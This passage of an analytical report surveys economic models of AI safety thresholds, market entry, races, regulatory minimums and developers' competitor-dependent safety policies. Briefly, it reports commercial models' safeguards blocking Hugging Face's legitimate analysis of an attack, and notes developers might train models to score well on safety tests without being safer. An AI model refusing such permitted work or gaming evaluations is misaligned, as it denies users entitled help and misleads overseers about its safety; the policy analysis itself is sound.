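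Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI published no proof of either kind in the four cases. If xAI had published such proof for Grok 4.20, readers would have known that the refusals were genuine and that the company had not swapped in a safer model for the test, but not whether the questions were hard. A developer could also publish a commitment to its secret questions before the test, so that a trusted examiner could later confirm that it hadn't replaced the ones its model failed.

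## Economic theory: market entry when a new company faces a looser threshold

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, was better at finishing tasks, so a rival with a looser safety threshold could have sold a similar model and taken some of OpenAI's customers. Jagadeesan and colleagues study this kind of competition mathematically, calculating how much training data a new company needs to catch up with an established one that has a stricter threshold.

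Large AI companies collect data from their users, train better models with it and attract more users. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this cycle and finds that a few companies hold most of the market for general-purpose AI. The usual worry is that newcomers can't catch up at all, and if performance were all that mattered, the company with the most data would stay ahead. But an established company also has to avoid scandal, and the model least likely to cause one may not be the most useful.

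### The two companies

An incumbent and an entrant each train a model by ridge regression, a simple method that predicts an output as a weighted sum of the input's features. A penalty on large weights keeps the model from fitting individual examples too closely. Each company chooses the strength of this penalty and, as in the earlier two-target example, the share of its training examples to label with the useful output rather than the safe one.

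Each company minimises its performance loss while staying within its own safety threshold, τ. If it exceeds τ, the damage to its reputation puts it out of the competition. Users choose the best-performing model among the companies that remain. The incumbent's τ is lower, and therefore stricter, than the entrant's.

Regulation is one reason for this difference. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the US executive order of 2023 and a California bill of 2024, both of which put stricter duties on companies that train with a great deal of computing. (Neither is in force now, though later laws also go easier on smaller companies.)

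Public attention is the other reason. Suppose two models each misbehave once in a million queries. A company that receives a billion queries a day will have 1,000 incidents a day, while one that receives 100,000 will have one every ten days. Journalists will probably notice the large company's incidents much sooner. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that both effects exist but don't measure either.

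The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of training examples the entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance without exceeding its own safety threshold. It is an amount of data, not a standard for how safe a model must be.

### When the incumbent has unlimited data

In the simplest case, the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety limit. The incumbent's model then has no errors from lack of data, but it still has to blend the useful and safe outputs. If L* is the squared distance between the two targets, the blend leaves the incumbent with a performance loss of (√L* − √τ)². With L* = 1 and τ = 0.25, that is 0.25, and more data can't reduce it. (The paper's proof sketch leaves out the square, but the theorem includes it.)

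The entrant can label every example with the useful output, so its performance loss comes only from having limited data. That loss shrinks in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is the number of examples and ν is the scaling exponent. Jagadeesan and colleagues use ν = 0.34, a figure they take from a 2022 study of language models. At that rate, doubling the data cuts the loss by about 21 per cent. The entrant catches up when the two losses are equal:

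N^(−ν) = (√L* − √τ)², which gives N = (√L* − √τ)^(−2/ν).

With ν = 0.34, the exponent on the right-hand side is about −5.9. The table shows the result for three safety thresholds when L* = 1.

| Incumbent's safety threshold τ | Incumbent's performance loss | Relative amount of data the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 59 |
| 0.49 | 0.09 | 1,190 |
| 0.81 | 0.01 | 760,000 |

The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so only the ratios between these amounts are meaningful. A value of 59, for example, doesn't mean 59 documents. An entrant needs less data to match an incumbent with a stricter threshold. Matching one with a threshold of 0.81 takes about 13,000 times as much data as matching one with a stricter threshold of 0.25.

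The ratios are very sensitive to the exponent. If ν were 0.28 instead of 0.34, the ratio between the last row and the first would be about 98,000 instead of 13,000. So the direction of the result is much more reliable than its size.

The entrant also needs more data when the targets are closer together. If L* falls from 1 to 0.5 while the incumbent's threshold stays at 0.25, the number of data points the entrant needs rises from 59 to about 10,500, because the limit now reduces the incumbent's performance much less. If L* is no higher than the incumbent's threshold τ, the incumbent can label everything with the useful output and still meet its limit, so an entrant with a finite amount of data can never match it.

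In the other cases, an entrant with a finite amount of data can, surprisingly, catch up with an incumbent that has infinitely more. But that finite amount may still be more than anyone can collect.

### Why extra data helps a constrained company less

Real incumbents have limited data too, and for them the safety limit has a further cost. It makes each additional example less useful.

Suppose a company labels 90 per cent of its examples with the useful output and 10 per cent with the safe one, and the two are a distance of 1 apart. If its model blends the labels evenly, the performance loss is 0.01, as in the earlier example. A model that fits individual examples too closely would give the fully safe answer wherever an example had a safe label. About a tenth of its answers would then be a distance of 1 from the useful output, for a loss of 0.1, ten times as high.

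The company can prevent this with a stronger penalty on large weights, which makes the model smooth over differences between neighbouring examples. But the penalty also smooths over real detail about what users want, so the company learns less from its data than a company with only one kind of label.

Jagadeesan and colleagues find that a constrained company's performance improves in three stages as its dataset grows. At first, most of the loss comes from having too little data, and the loss falls with the usual exponent of 0.34. Later the mixed labels begin to interfere, and the exponent drops to ν/(ν + 1), or about 0.25, so doubling the data cuts the loss by only 16 per cent. Eventually most of the remaining loss comes from the mixing itself, so the exponent is zero and extra data hardly helps.

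An unconstrained entrant keeps its exponent of 0.34 throughout. During the incumbent's middle stage, the amount of data the entrant needs to keep up therefore grows only as the incumbent's data to the power 0.25/0.34, or about 0.75. If the incumbent doubles its data, the entrant needs about 68 per cent more. Once the incumbent reaches the last stage, the amount the entrant needs stops growing.

The next table gives an example for an incumbent with a safety threshold of 0.81. It sets all the unknown constants to 1, so the units are again arbitrary.

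| Incumbent's data | Data the entrant needs | Entrant's need as a share of the incumbent's data |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 5,400 | 54% |
| 1 million | 167,000 | 17% |
| 10 million | 760,000 | 8% |
| 1 billion | 760,000 | 0.08% |

The entrant has no real advantage until the incumbent's dataset reaches about 870. If the incumbent's safety threshold were 0.25 instead of 0.81, the advantage would begin at about 8. Nobody knows which row describes today's AI companies, so the last row's very favorable result for newcomers may not apply to them. If leading developers are still in the first stage, a looser safety threshold would hardly reduce the data a newcomer needs.

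### When both companies have a limit

An entrant with no safety limit is unrealistic, so Jagadeesan and colleagues also study one whose limit is looser than the incumbent's. They again give the incumbent unlimited data. The result depends on the gap between the performance losses the two companies would have if both had unlimited data. If the entrant's limit is even slightly looser, this gap is positive and the entrant needs only a finite dataset to enter the market.

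The amount rises very quickly as the gap closes. While the gap is large, halving it multiplies the entrant's need by about 8. When the gap is smaller, halving it multiplies the need by about 15, because the entrant now has mixed labels too and learns less from each example. (The paper mentions a possible third stage with an even steeper rise. That stage requires a parameter δ to exceed 1, whereas a scaling exponent of 0.34 requires δ to be below 0.34, so it can't occur with the figure for language models.)

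In the following example, the incumbent's safety threshold is 0.64 and the constants are again set to 1.

| Entrant's safety threshold | Gap in achievable performance loss | Data the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no effective limit) | 0.040 | 13,000 |
| 0.81 | 0.030 | 100,000 |
| 0.72 | 0.017 | 1.4 million |
| 0.66 | 0.005 | 260 million |
| 0.64 | 0 | No finite amount is enough |

Tightening the entrant's threshold from 1.00 to 0.81 narrows the gap by only a quarter but multiplies the need by about eight. Giving small companies a slightly looser limit would therefore do very little to encourage competition. The limit would have to be a lot looser, which would mean accepting a much less safe model.

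### More competition, less safety

Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny of dominant companies can make the market more competitive. They also warn of "a race to the bottom for safety", in which newcomers succeed by committing safety violations that would ruin a larger company's reputation. They don't calculate how much safety is worth giving up for more competition, leaving that to later research.

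In the first example above, the incumbent's safety loss is 0.25 and the unconstrained entrant's is 1, so users who switch get a model with four times the safety loss. At entry they gain nothing in performance, because the market-entry threshold is the point where the two models perform equally well. They gain only if the entrant later collects more data, or if competition lowers prices, which the theory leaves out.

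The mathematics also doesn't justify calling this a "race" to the bottom, in which each company loosens its standards in response to the others. Here both thresholds are fixed, so the incumbent can't loosen its own to win customers back. The theory shows users moving to a less safe company, which is still a problem, but it doesn't show standards falling over time.

The analysis also doesn't cover what happens after the entrant succeeds, and Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that the new company might not survive. If scrutiny grows with size, an entrant that attracts most of the users will soon face the incumbent's safety threshold, so its advantage may be brief. It would then have to relabel some of its data with safe outputs and would fall behind an incumbent with unlimited data.

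### Do language models behave like this?

Ridge regression is a reasonable starting point because it reproduces how a language model's loss falls with more data when the model has a single goal. There is less evidence for the theory's more important claim, that progress slows in stages when there are two competing goals. In slides about the paper, Jagadeesan and colleagues list a comparison with real language models as future work. They also approximate each company's loss and, for simplicity, don't calculate how large the error might be.

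The main results assume that a company's safety loss depends only on how it labels its data, not on how much data it has. This assumption favors a small entrant, because a model trained on few examples may make dangerous mistakes as well as unhelpful ones. In an appendix, Jagadeesan and colleagues let the amount of data affect safety too. The result keeps the same form when the incumbent has unlimited data, which removes its extra errors, and the entrant has no safety limit to break.

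For the other two cases, they prove only upper bounds on how much data the entrant needs. These bounds support the general finding that an entrant can need less data than a large incumbent has, but can be very loose. For an incumbent with a safety threshold of 0.25 and a very large dataset, the bound is about 137,000 in the units used above, compared with 59 in the exact result for unlimited data. According to the appendix, a company with too little data may be unable to meet its safety limit whatever labels it chooses. Safety could then be a barrier to entry for a small company with a real limit.

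The theory also assumes that safety and usefulness conflict, and the aftermath of the July break-in at Hugging Face suggests that they sometimes do. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) reports that the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours. A looser limit appears to have won a user for a less established developer, much as the theory predicts. However, safeguards weren't the only difference, because Hugging Face could also run GLM 5.2 on its own machines without sending the attacker's data or stolen credentials elsewhere.

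Other kinds of safety may involve no such conflict. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the example of requiring a model to be accurate for several groups of people. If one model can be perfectly accurate for every group, an incumbent with unlimited data can meet the requirement and keep all its users.

### What if customers care about safety?

The theory assumes that users care only about performance and all judge it the same way. If users want different things, a newcomer can specialise, for example in legal work, without matching the incumbent overall. If they also care about price, it can compete by charging less. Provos reports that Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM 5.2, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5. Many customers would accept a somewhat worse model at less than a tenth of the price, so a newcomer may need less data than the theory suggests.

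Customers who value safety would make entry harder for a company with loose limits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies are willing to do extra safety training themselves or pay the provider to do it.

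Tsoy finds that these businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because it shares the gains with its customers. For example, suppose the provider charges by subscription and has half the bargaining power, and the usefulness of its safety data to the businesses grows with the square root of the amount. As long as the businesses still add their own safety data, the provider collects about a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry.

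In such a market, a travel agency would count the expected cost of accidents as part of a model's price, so an entrant with a less safe model would have to charge less or offer noticeably better performance. This would weaken or possibly reverse the advantage that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe.

But Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful, because the company has already chosen its balance between safety and usefulness and the data helps it reach that balance accurately. This assumption suits accidental errors, such as bad legal advice, better than deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyber attack doesn't want a safer model, and the victims have no say in which model the attacker uses. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis. For those risks, the assumption that users ignore safety is probably closer to the truth, at least for the users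 most likely to cause harm.

### The argument that safety rules protect incumbents

Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the barrier to entry only in terms of data. The *International AI Safety Report* also lists computing power and highly skilled staff, and puts the total cost of a leading model in early 2025 at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. A looser safety threshold may do little for a company that can't raise that money.

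Safety rules can also add costs that are no lower for smaller companies. In an invented example, audits and reports cost $5 million a year, which is 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. The theory leaves out these costs and includes only the performance a company gives up to meet safety requirements.

Provos makes this argument against a law Anthropic has proposed. The law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if their developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered companies would have to get outside evaluations and report regularly, and courts could pause their future releases. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators. Provos argues that if the law required rivals to have the same, Anthropic's voluntary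 expense would become a barrier that protects it from competition.

He acknowledges that the proposed thresholds would spare small companies. He worries about well-funded challengers, which would come under the rules just as they became serious competitors. The spending test could bring such a company under the rules before it had earned anything.

Provos doesn't estimate what compliance would cost. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, even $20 million would be only 2 per cent of the budget, which is unlikely to stop it entering the market. Delay could matter more, because a challenger that waits months for an evaluation may miss its best chance to win customers while the incumbent keeps earning money from models already on sale. Provos mentions delay, and his argument would be stronger if it relied mainly on that. He also develops software that runs on open models, so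 he has an interest in the outcome of this dispute, as does Anthropic.

Incumbents may also help write the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies that are supposed to oversee it. The economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. According to the paper, AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms control most of the resources. The paper adds that the risk of capture doesn't make all regulation futile or harmful.

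### How the two arguments fit together

Jagadeesan and colleagues and Provos mostly describe different requirements, which is why they seem to disagree about whether safety requirements help newcomers. A stricter safety threshold for the incumbent alone helps the entrant by making the incumbent's model less useful, while a fixed cost for everyone hurts the smaller company more. A single law could do both, and the result would depend on the amounts. For example, if the incumbent's stricter limit saves an entrant $100 million in data, the entrant is still better off if compliance costs it $20 million, but worse off if compliance and delay together cost it $150 million.

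Under this theory, incumbents even have a reason to lobby for the rules that Provos fears. In the example with an incumbent at 0.64, lowering the entrant's safety threshold from 0.81 to 0.72 raises the data it needs from 100,000 to 1.4 million. An incumbent that persuaded a regulator to make this change would gain considerable protection from competition, even if compliance cost nothing. But the change would also make the entrant's model safer, so the incumbent's motive is little evidence of whether the public would benefit.

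A newcomer that could match the leading models might be too large to qualify for a looser limit. If matching them costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the company will probably use enough computing in training to fall under many of the rules for large developers. It would then have no legal reason for a looser threshold, and only the difference in public attention would remain. A company that could match the incumbent with far less data might also need much less computing and stay below the legal limits. In the theory, this is possible only if the incumbent's safety limit greatly reduces its performance.

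### Follow-up work and what a test would involve

The follow-up work has so far been mostly theoretical. Tsoy discusses the 2024 paper but studies how much companies invest in safety, not how newcomers enter. His market has a single provider, so it can't show whether a second one would succeed. In *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) examine how much data it takes to train one model for several competing tasks. They prove that for some kinds of loss, this requires extra data even if the learner already has the best possible solution to each task separately. This makes it more plausible that competing goals make learning less efficient, but it doesn't confirm the stages or exponents that Jagadeesan and colleagues found.

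Researchers could test these predictions directly by training language models on datasets of increasing size, once with only useful answers and once with a tenth of the answers replaced by safe ones. If the theory is right, a hundredfold increase in data should cut the performance loss by a factor of about 4.8 without the safe answers. With them, the factor should be about 3.2 during the middle stage, and adding more data should eventually bring almost no improvement. The test would also show roughly how much data a company can train on before its safety limit starts to slow its improvement.

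A test of the market would be harder. Researchers would need to know how much data each company used and how much scrutiny it faced, and they would have to separate the effect of looser safety limits from that of lower prices. For example, a customer might have chosen GLM 5.2 because it is cheaper than its American rivals, because customers can run it themselves, or because it helped with work that other models refused.

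## Economic theory: minimum standards set by a regulator

The market-entry theory takes each company's safety limit as given. In other economic models, developers choose how safe to make their systems and a regulator can set a minimum. These models measure safety rather than safety loss, so in this section a higher number means a safer system and a stricter standard means a higher minimum.

### Rivalry without a standard

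*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

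A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If n teams compete and none knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

s = μ/(n × e),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, two teams with full enmity choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five such teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the two teams were only half as hostile, they would choose full safety.

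Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams can see each other's skill, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, which averages one third in this example. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Publishing the results of capability tests could therefore increase the risk of disaster, at least when developers are this hostile.

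The model has no regulator, but it is easy to add one to the example with two hostile teams:

| Minimum | Team A's safety | Team B's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.70 for team A only | 0.70 | 0.62 | 34% |
| 0.70 for both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 30% |

A minimum safety standard that applies only to team A also makes team B safer, because B can keep up without cutting safety as much. B wins more often, in 57 per cent of races, but A's expected payoff still rises from 0.25 to 0.30 because the rule prevents some disasters, in which A would have gained nothing.

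### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

The result can be the opposite when the two companies are partners. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
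2. The developer chooses the safety and performance of the base model.
3. The specialist adds more safety, more performance or both.
4. They sell the product and share the revenue.

If either company pulls out, neither earns anything. In the paper's first version, the companies also bargain over their shares of the revenue after the regulator's announcement.

In the simplest case, which leaves out performance, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the two companies split revenue equally. With no rule, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.188.

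Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which is below its current safety level. The developer knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it can spend nothing on safety and still collect half the revenue. The specialist pays for all of the safety and stops at 0.49, which leaves the product less safe than before and the specialist with almost no profit.

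| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Base model's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.372 | 0 |
| 0.40 | None of its own | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

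The minimum of 0.49 and the pair in the last row are examples from the paper, and the other rows are calculated with its formulas. In Laufer and colleagues' model, when the companies bargain after learning of the 0.49 minimum, the developer gets 88 per cent of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and final safety is still 0.49.

With an equal revenue split, a minimum that applies only to the specialist lowers safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. At 0.50 or above, the rule prevents the product from becoming less safe than it was. The range is narrower when the specialist gets more of the revenue, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, it exists for every split that gives both companies some revenue.

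In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues extend the result to products with both safety and performance. A weak rule on the specialist can still backfire as long as both companies would invest in both qualities without any rule. This requires that customers pay something for safety and that improving one quality doesn't make the other much more expensive. If customers pay nothing for safety, the companies provide none, so a weak rule can't reduce it. The result therefore fits accidental errors better than deliberate misuse, as Tsoy's does. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in this model.

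A regulator could avoid the problem by setting the specialist's minimum above the current level of safety. That is harder with many specialists, because a single minimum may be above the current level in one field and below it in another. In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a single minimum lowers safety in two of the three fields.

The model also covers only a single rule, not the laws that might follow it. A weak law might lead to a stronger one, or it might persuade legislators that they have done enough. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers both possibilities and finds the evidence unclear. If weak laws tend to lead to stronger ones, a small initial loss of safety could be worth accepting.

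### Rules that leave both companies better off

Minimums of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist (the last row of the table) double final safety and raise both companies' profits by a third. Without a rule, each company bears the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the revenue from it, so both invest too little. An informal promise can't solve this, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by adding less than it promised. The developer expects this, so it adds less too. A rule that binds both companies removes the problem.

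Laufer and colleagues prove that such a rule exists for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. The regulator raises the developer's minimum slightly above what the developer would have chosen, and raises the specialist's minimum by twice as much. Each company then pays for its own small addition and earns its share of the revenue from both additions.

Stricter minimums benefit the companies only up to a point. In the worked example, their profits peak at the minimums in the last row. At minimums of 0.75 and 1.50, profits are the same as without a rule, and anything stricter leaves both companies worse off than having no rule. AI companies that ask for regulation may therefore sincerely want it, but prefer a weaker rule than the public would choose.

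The mathematics depends on the assumption that safety adds up along the chain, so the specialist starts from the level of safety the developer provided. But adapting a model can weaken its safety training, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, especially when the weights are public. The specialist might then have to spend money just to restore that level.

### When the penalty is too small to matter

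Laufer and colleagues assume that a company can't profitably break the rule. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) instead let a developer miss the threshold and pay a penalty. They study rules like the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, and their threshold applies to openness, on a scale from 0 for a closed model to 1 for a model with all its components public and no restrictions on use. The penalty can represent the cost of the duties that open models are exempt from.

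More openness makes it cheaper for a specialist to adapt the model. The developer gains some reputation and saves on running costs, but it loses sales and has to pay for documentation and release. If the developer would otherwise keep all the sales revenue, and the other constants come from one of the paper's examples, a closed model earns it 0.99 before any penalty. Raising openness to 0.3 reduces this to about 0.47, so the developer complies with a threshold of 0.3 only if the penalty is above 0.52. If the penalty is smaller, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. At a threshold of 0.6, compliance would lose money, so the developer pays any penalty up to 0.99 and withdraws the model if the penalty is higher.

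Qiu and colleagues find that the effect of a rule also depends on the model's initial performance. When performance is low, some combinations of threshold and penalty leave both the developer and the specialist better off, because the specialist's improvements add a lot of revenue. When it is high, a rule can at most shift profit from the developer to the specialist. A developer with a leading model therefore has the most to lose by complying, and a penalty that makes its weaker rivals comply may not be enough to make it do so.

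Qiu and colleagues make no prediction about safety, and say that a regulator would have to consider the risks of more capable models separately. But the calculation about penalties also applies to safety thresholds. California's maximum fine of $1 million, for example, is small compared with the revenue from a leading model, so a developer might well choose to pay it if the fine were the only consequence.

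### Rewards for exceeding the minimum

Under a plain minimum, a company has no reason to be safer than the rule requires. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple case in which safety costs money and brings no extra revenue. Every developer that enters the market spends just enough to meet the minimum, and developers whose models are worth less than that cost stay out.

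One proposal adds a prize to the minimum standard. Developers submit their models to the regulator, which rejects any below the minimum and pairs the rest at random. The developer of the safer model in each pair wins a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval, and the other model can still go on sale. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losing developer doesn't get back what it spent on safety.

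Suppose, with invented figures, that meeting the minimum costs $40 million and that developers value the prize at between zero and $50 million, with every value equally likely. A developer that values it at $30 million has a 60 per cent chance of beating a random rival, because developers that want the prize more spend more on safety. Its best plan is to spend $49 million, which is $9 million more than the minimum requires. In return for the extra $9 million, its winnings are worth $18 million to it on average.

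The prize can also bring more developers into the regulated market. If the same developer's model were worth only $35 million on release, the developer would stay out under a plain minimum that cost $40 million to meet, but the expected net gain of $9 million from the prize would make entering worthwhile.

Bornstein and colleagues report that their scheme raises compliance by over 20 per cent and participation by up to 15 per cent compared with a plain minimum. These figures come from calculations with assumed valuations, not from the behaviour of real companies. The scheme needs an accurate safety score, and a prize would give developers another reason to train their models to do well on the test. They assume that a developer can't raise its score without becoming safer. Experience with training judges and recognisable tests makes this doubtful.

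All developers face the same minimum in this scheme. Bornstein and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume, as Jagadeesan and colleagues do, that newer companies face looser limits. That criticism seems too quick, since the looser limits in the market-entry theory can come from public attention as well as from law, so nobody has to grant them.

### Does a fixed minimum buy safety efficiently?

A developer can reduce risk in many ways, and a regulator that makes a rule about one of them may not have chosen the best. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Within that limit, the developer should choose the measures that prevent the most harm for each unit of usefulness lost.

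For example, suppose a developer will accept a 6 per cent loss of usefulness. Monitoring its internal AI agents reduces usefulness by 1 per cent and prevents 30 units of harm, vetting customers reduces it by 2 per cent and prevents 24, and halving the violation rate reduces it by 5 per cent and prevents 10. If the developer is free to choose and chooses well, it monitors and vets, which prevents 54 units of harm for a 3 per cent loss. If a regulator requires the lower violation rate, the developer can add only monitoring before it reaches its 6 per cent limit, and the harm prevented falls to 40 units.

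A limit on total risk would avoid this, because the developer could meet it in the cheapest way. Redwood Research considers such a limit unlikely to work in practice. It expects AI companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 per cent risk of AI takeover a year, which no regulator who believed the figure would allow. On that forecast, if a company passed a test of total risk, its risk assessment was probably wrong. Few people put the danger that high, but total risk is hard to estimate whether or not the forecast is right.

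The objection is also weaker if the rule makes the developer spend more. In the example, a developer that accepted an 8 per cent loss could take all three measures and prevent 64 units of harm. The race model suggests that budgets would be larger under a common rule, since a developer can afford more safety when its rivals have to provide it too.

Redwood Research accepts that its model describes some situations poorly. A developer under pressure from regulators, employees or the public will choose the least burdensome measures that satisfy them, and these may do little for safety. Redwood therefore favours measures that outsiders can evaluate even if the developer isn't sincerely trying to make them work. A numerical threshold can have that advantage, which may justify some inefficiency.

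Efficiency can also be an argument for unequal limits, because a company that can reduce harm more cheaply than another should reduce it more. Emissions trading achieves this for pollution by letting companies that exceed their limit buy allowances from those that stay below theirs. This works because emissions from different factories add up. It would work poorly for AI misuse, since an attacker can choose the least safe model, and extra safety at another company doesn't make up for it.

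### What unequal limits do to safety

| Model | Players | Who has to meet a limit | Predicted effect of unequal limits on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | Incumbent and entrant | Both, with a stricter limit for the incumbent | Users may move to the less safe company |
| Race (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman) | Rival teams | Nobody in the original; one or both teams in the extension above | A minimum for one team makes both safer, but a common minimum does more |
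| Shared product (Laufer and colleagues) | Developer and specialist | Either or both | A weak minimum for the specialist alone can lower safety; one for the developer alone cannot |
| Open release (Qiu and colleagues) | Developer and specialist | The developer, for openness only | No prediction |
| Auction (Bornstein and colleagues) | Many developers | All, with the same minimum | No prediction |

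The race and the shared product give opposite results mainly because one company's safety work affects the other differently in each case. With a shared product, a partner's safety work replaces the developer's own, so a rule that forces the partner to do more lets the developer do less. In a race, safety work slows a rival down, which gives the other team less reason to neglect safety. A real developer may be in both positions, competing with other developers while selling to specialists.

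The market-entry theory is more pessimistic than the race model because its companies can't change their limits. In the race model, the team not bound by the rule responds by taking more care, because a disaster would hurt it too. That is plausible for a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, but much less so for harm to strangers, such as fraud victims.

The economic models also differ on who pays for safety. In the shared-product model, customers pay. In the auction model, the regulator offers a prize, and in the market-entry model, nobody pays. Researchers could test whether business customers pay more for an AI model with a better independent safety grade when performance is the same.

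## Company policies and laws that hold competitors to different thresholds

Real companies can change their safety limits, unlike those in the market-entry theory, and several have policies that say they may lower their safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. Legislators have also set different limits by imposing some duties only on large developers. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed standards that would apply to all the leading developers.

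### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), lists at least six developers whose safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compare their models with competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is a rival's model, the baseline risk rises when the rival becomes less careful, and the same model then seems to add less risk.

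OpenAI has the most detailed clause, in the April 2025 framework that it said in August 2026 it was rewriting. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms what the other developer has done;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
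- publicly acknowledges the change;
- stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic's policy has loosened in stages. The 2023 version allowed the company to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead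 over its competitors. Whether it pauses therefore depends partly on how close its competitors are, even if they are careful.

Google DeepMind has made its policy slightly less dependent on what competitors do. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in version 3.0, in September 2025, but still says some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole field applies them. It may also lower the recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

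No company appears to have announced that it has used such a clause. OpenAI promised to make any change public, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used one. It is hardly evidence in Meta's case, because Meta's threshold already takes other models into account. Under its 2025 framework, a model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Once a rival releases an equally capable model, Meta's may no longer count as critical, and Meta doesn't have to invoke a clause.

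### The case for matching a rival

Suppose two models are equally capable and every would-be attacker knows about both. One answers any question about weapons and the other refuses. The second company's refusals then stop no attacks but still turn away some biologists with legitimate questions. Some of those customers will move to the first company, so the second company's standards could even increase the use of a model that is less safe in other ways too.

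OpenAI and Anthropic give a shorter version of this argument. OpenAI writes that its safeguards could reduce risk only so far if a rival lacked comparable ones. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic called the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards in such a case "small".

A company that falls behind may also lose influence over the others. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the method works best for the leading company, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

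The argument is persuasive for a company that knows what its rival has built and how attackers would respond, but that is a lot to know.

### What a company has to verify

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues divide the judgement into three steps. The company has to determine that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

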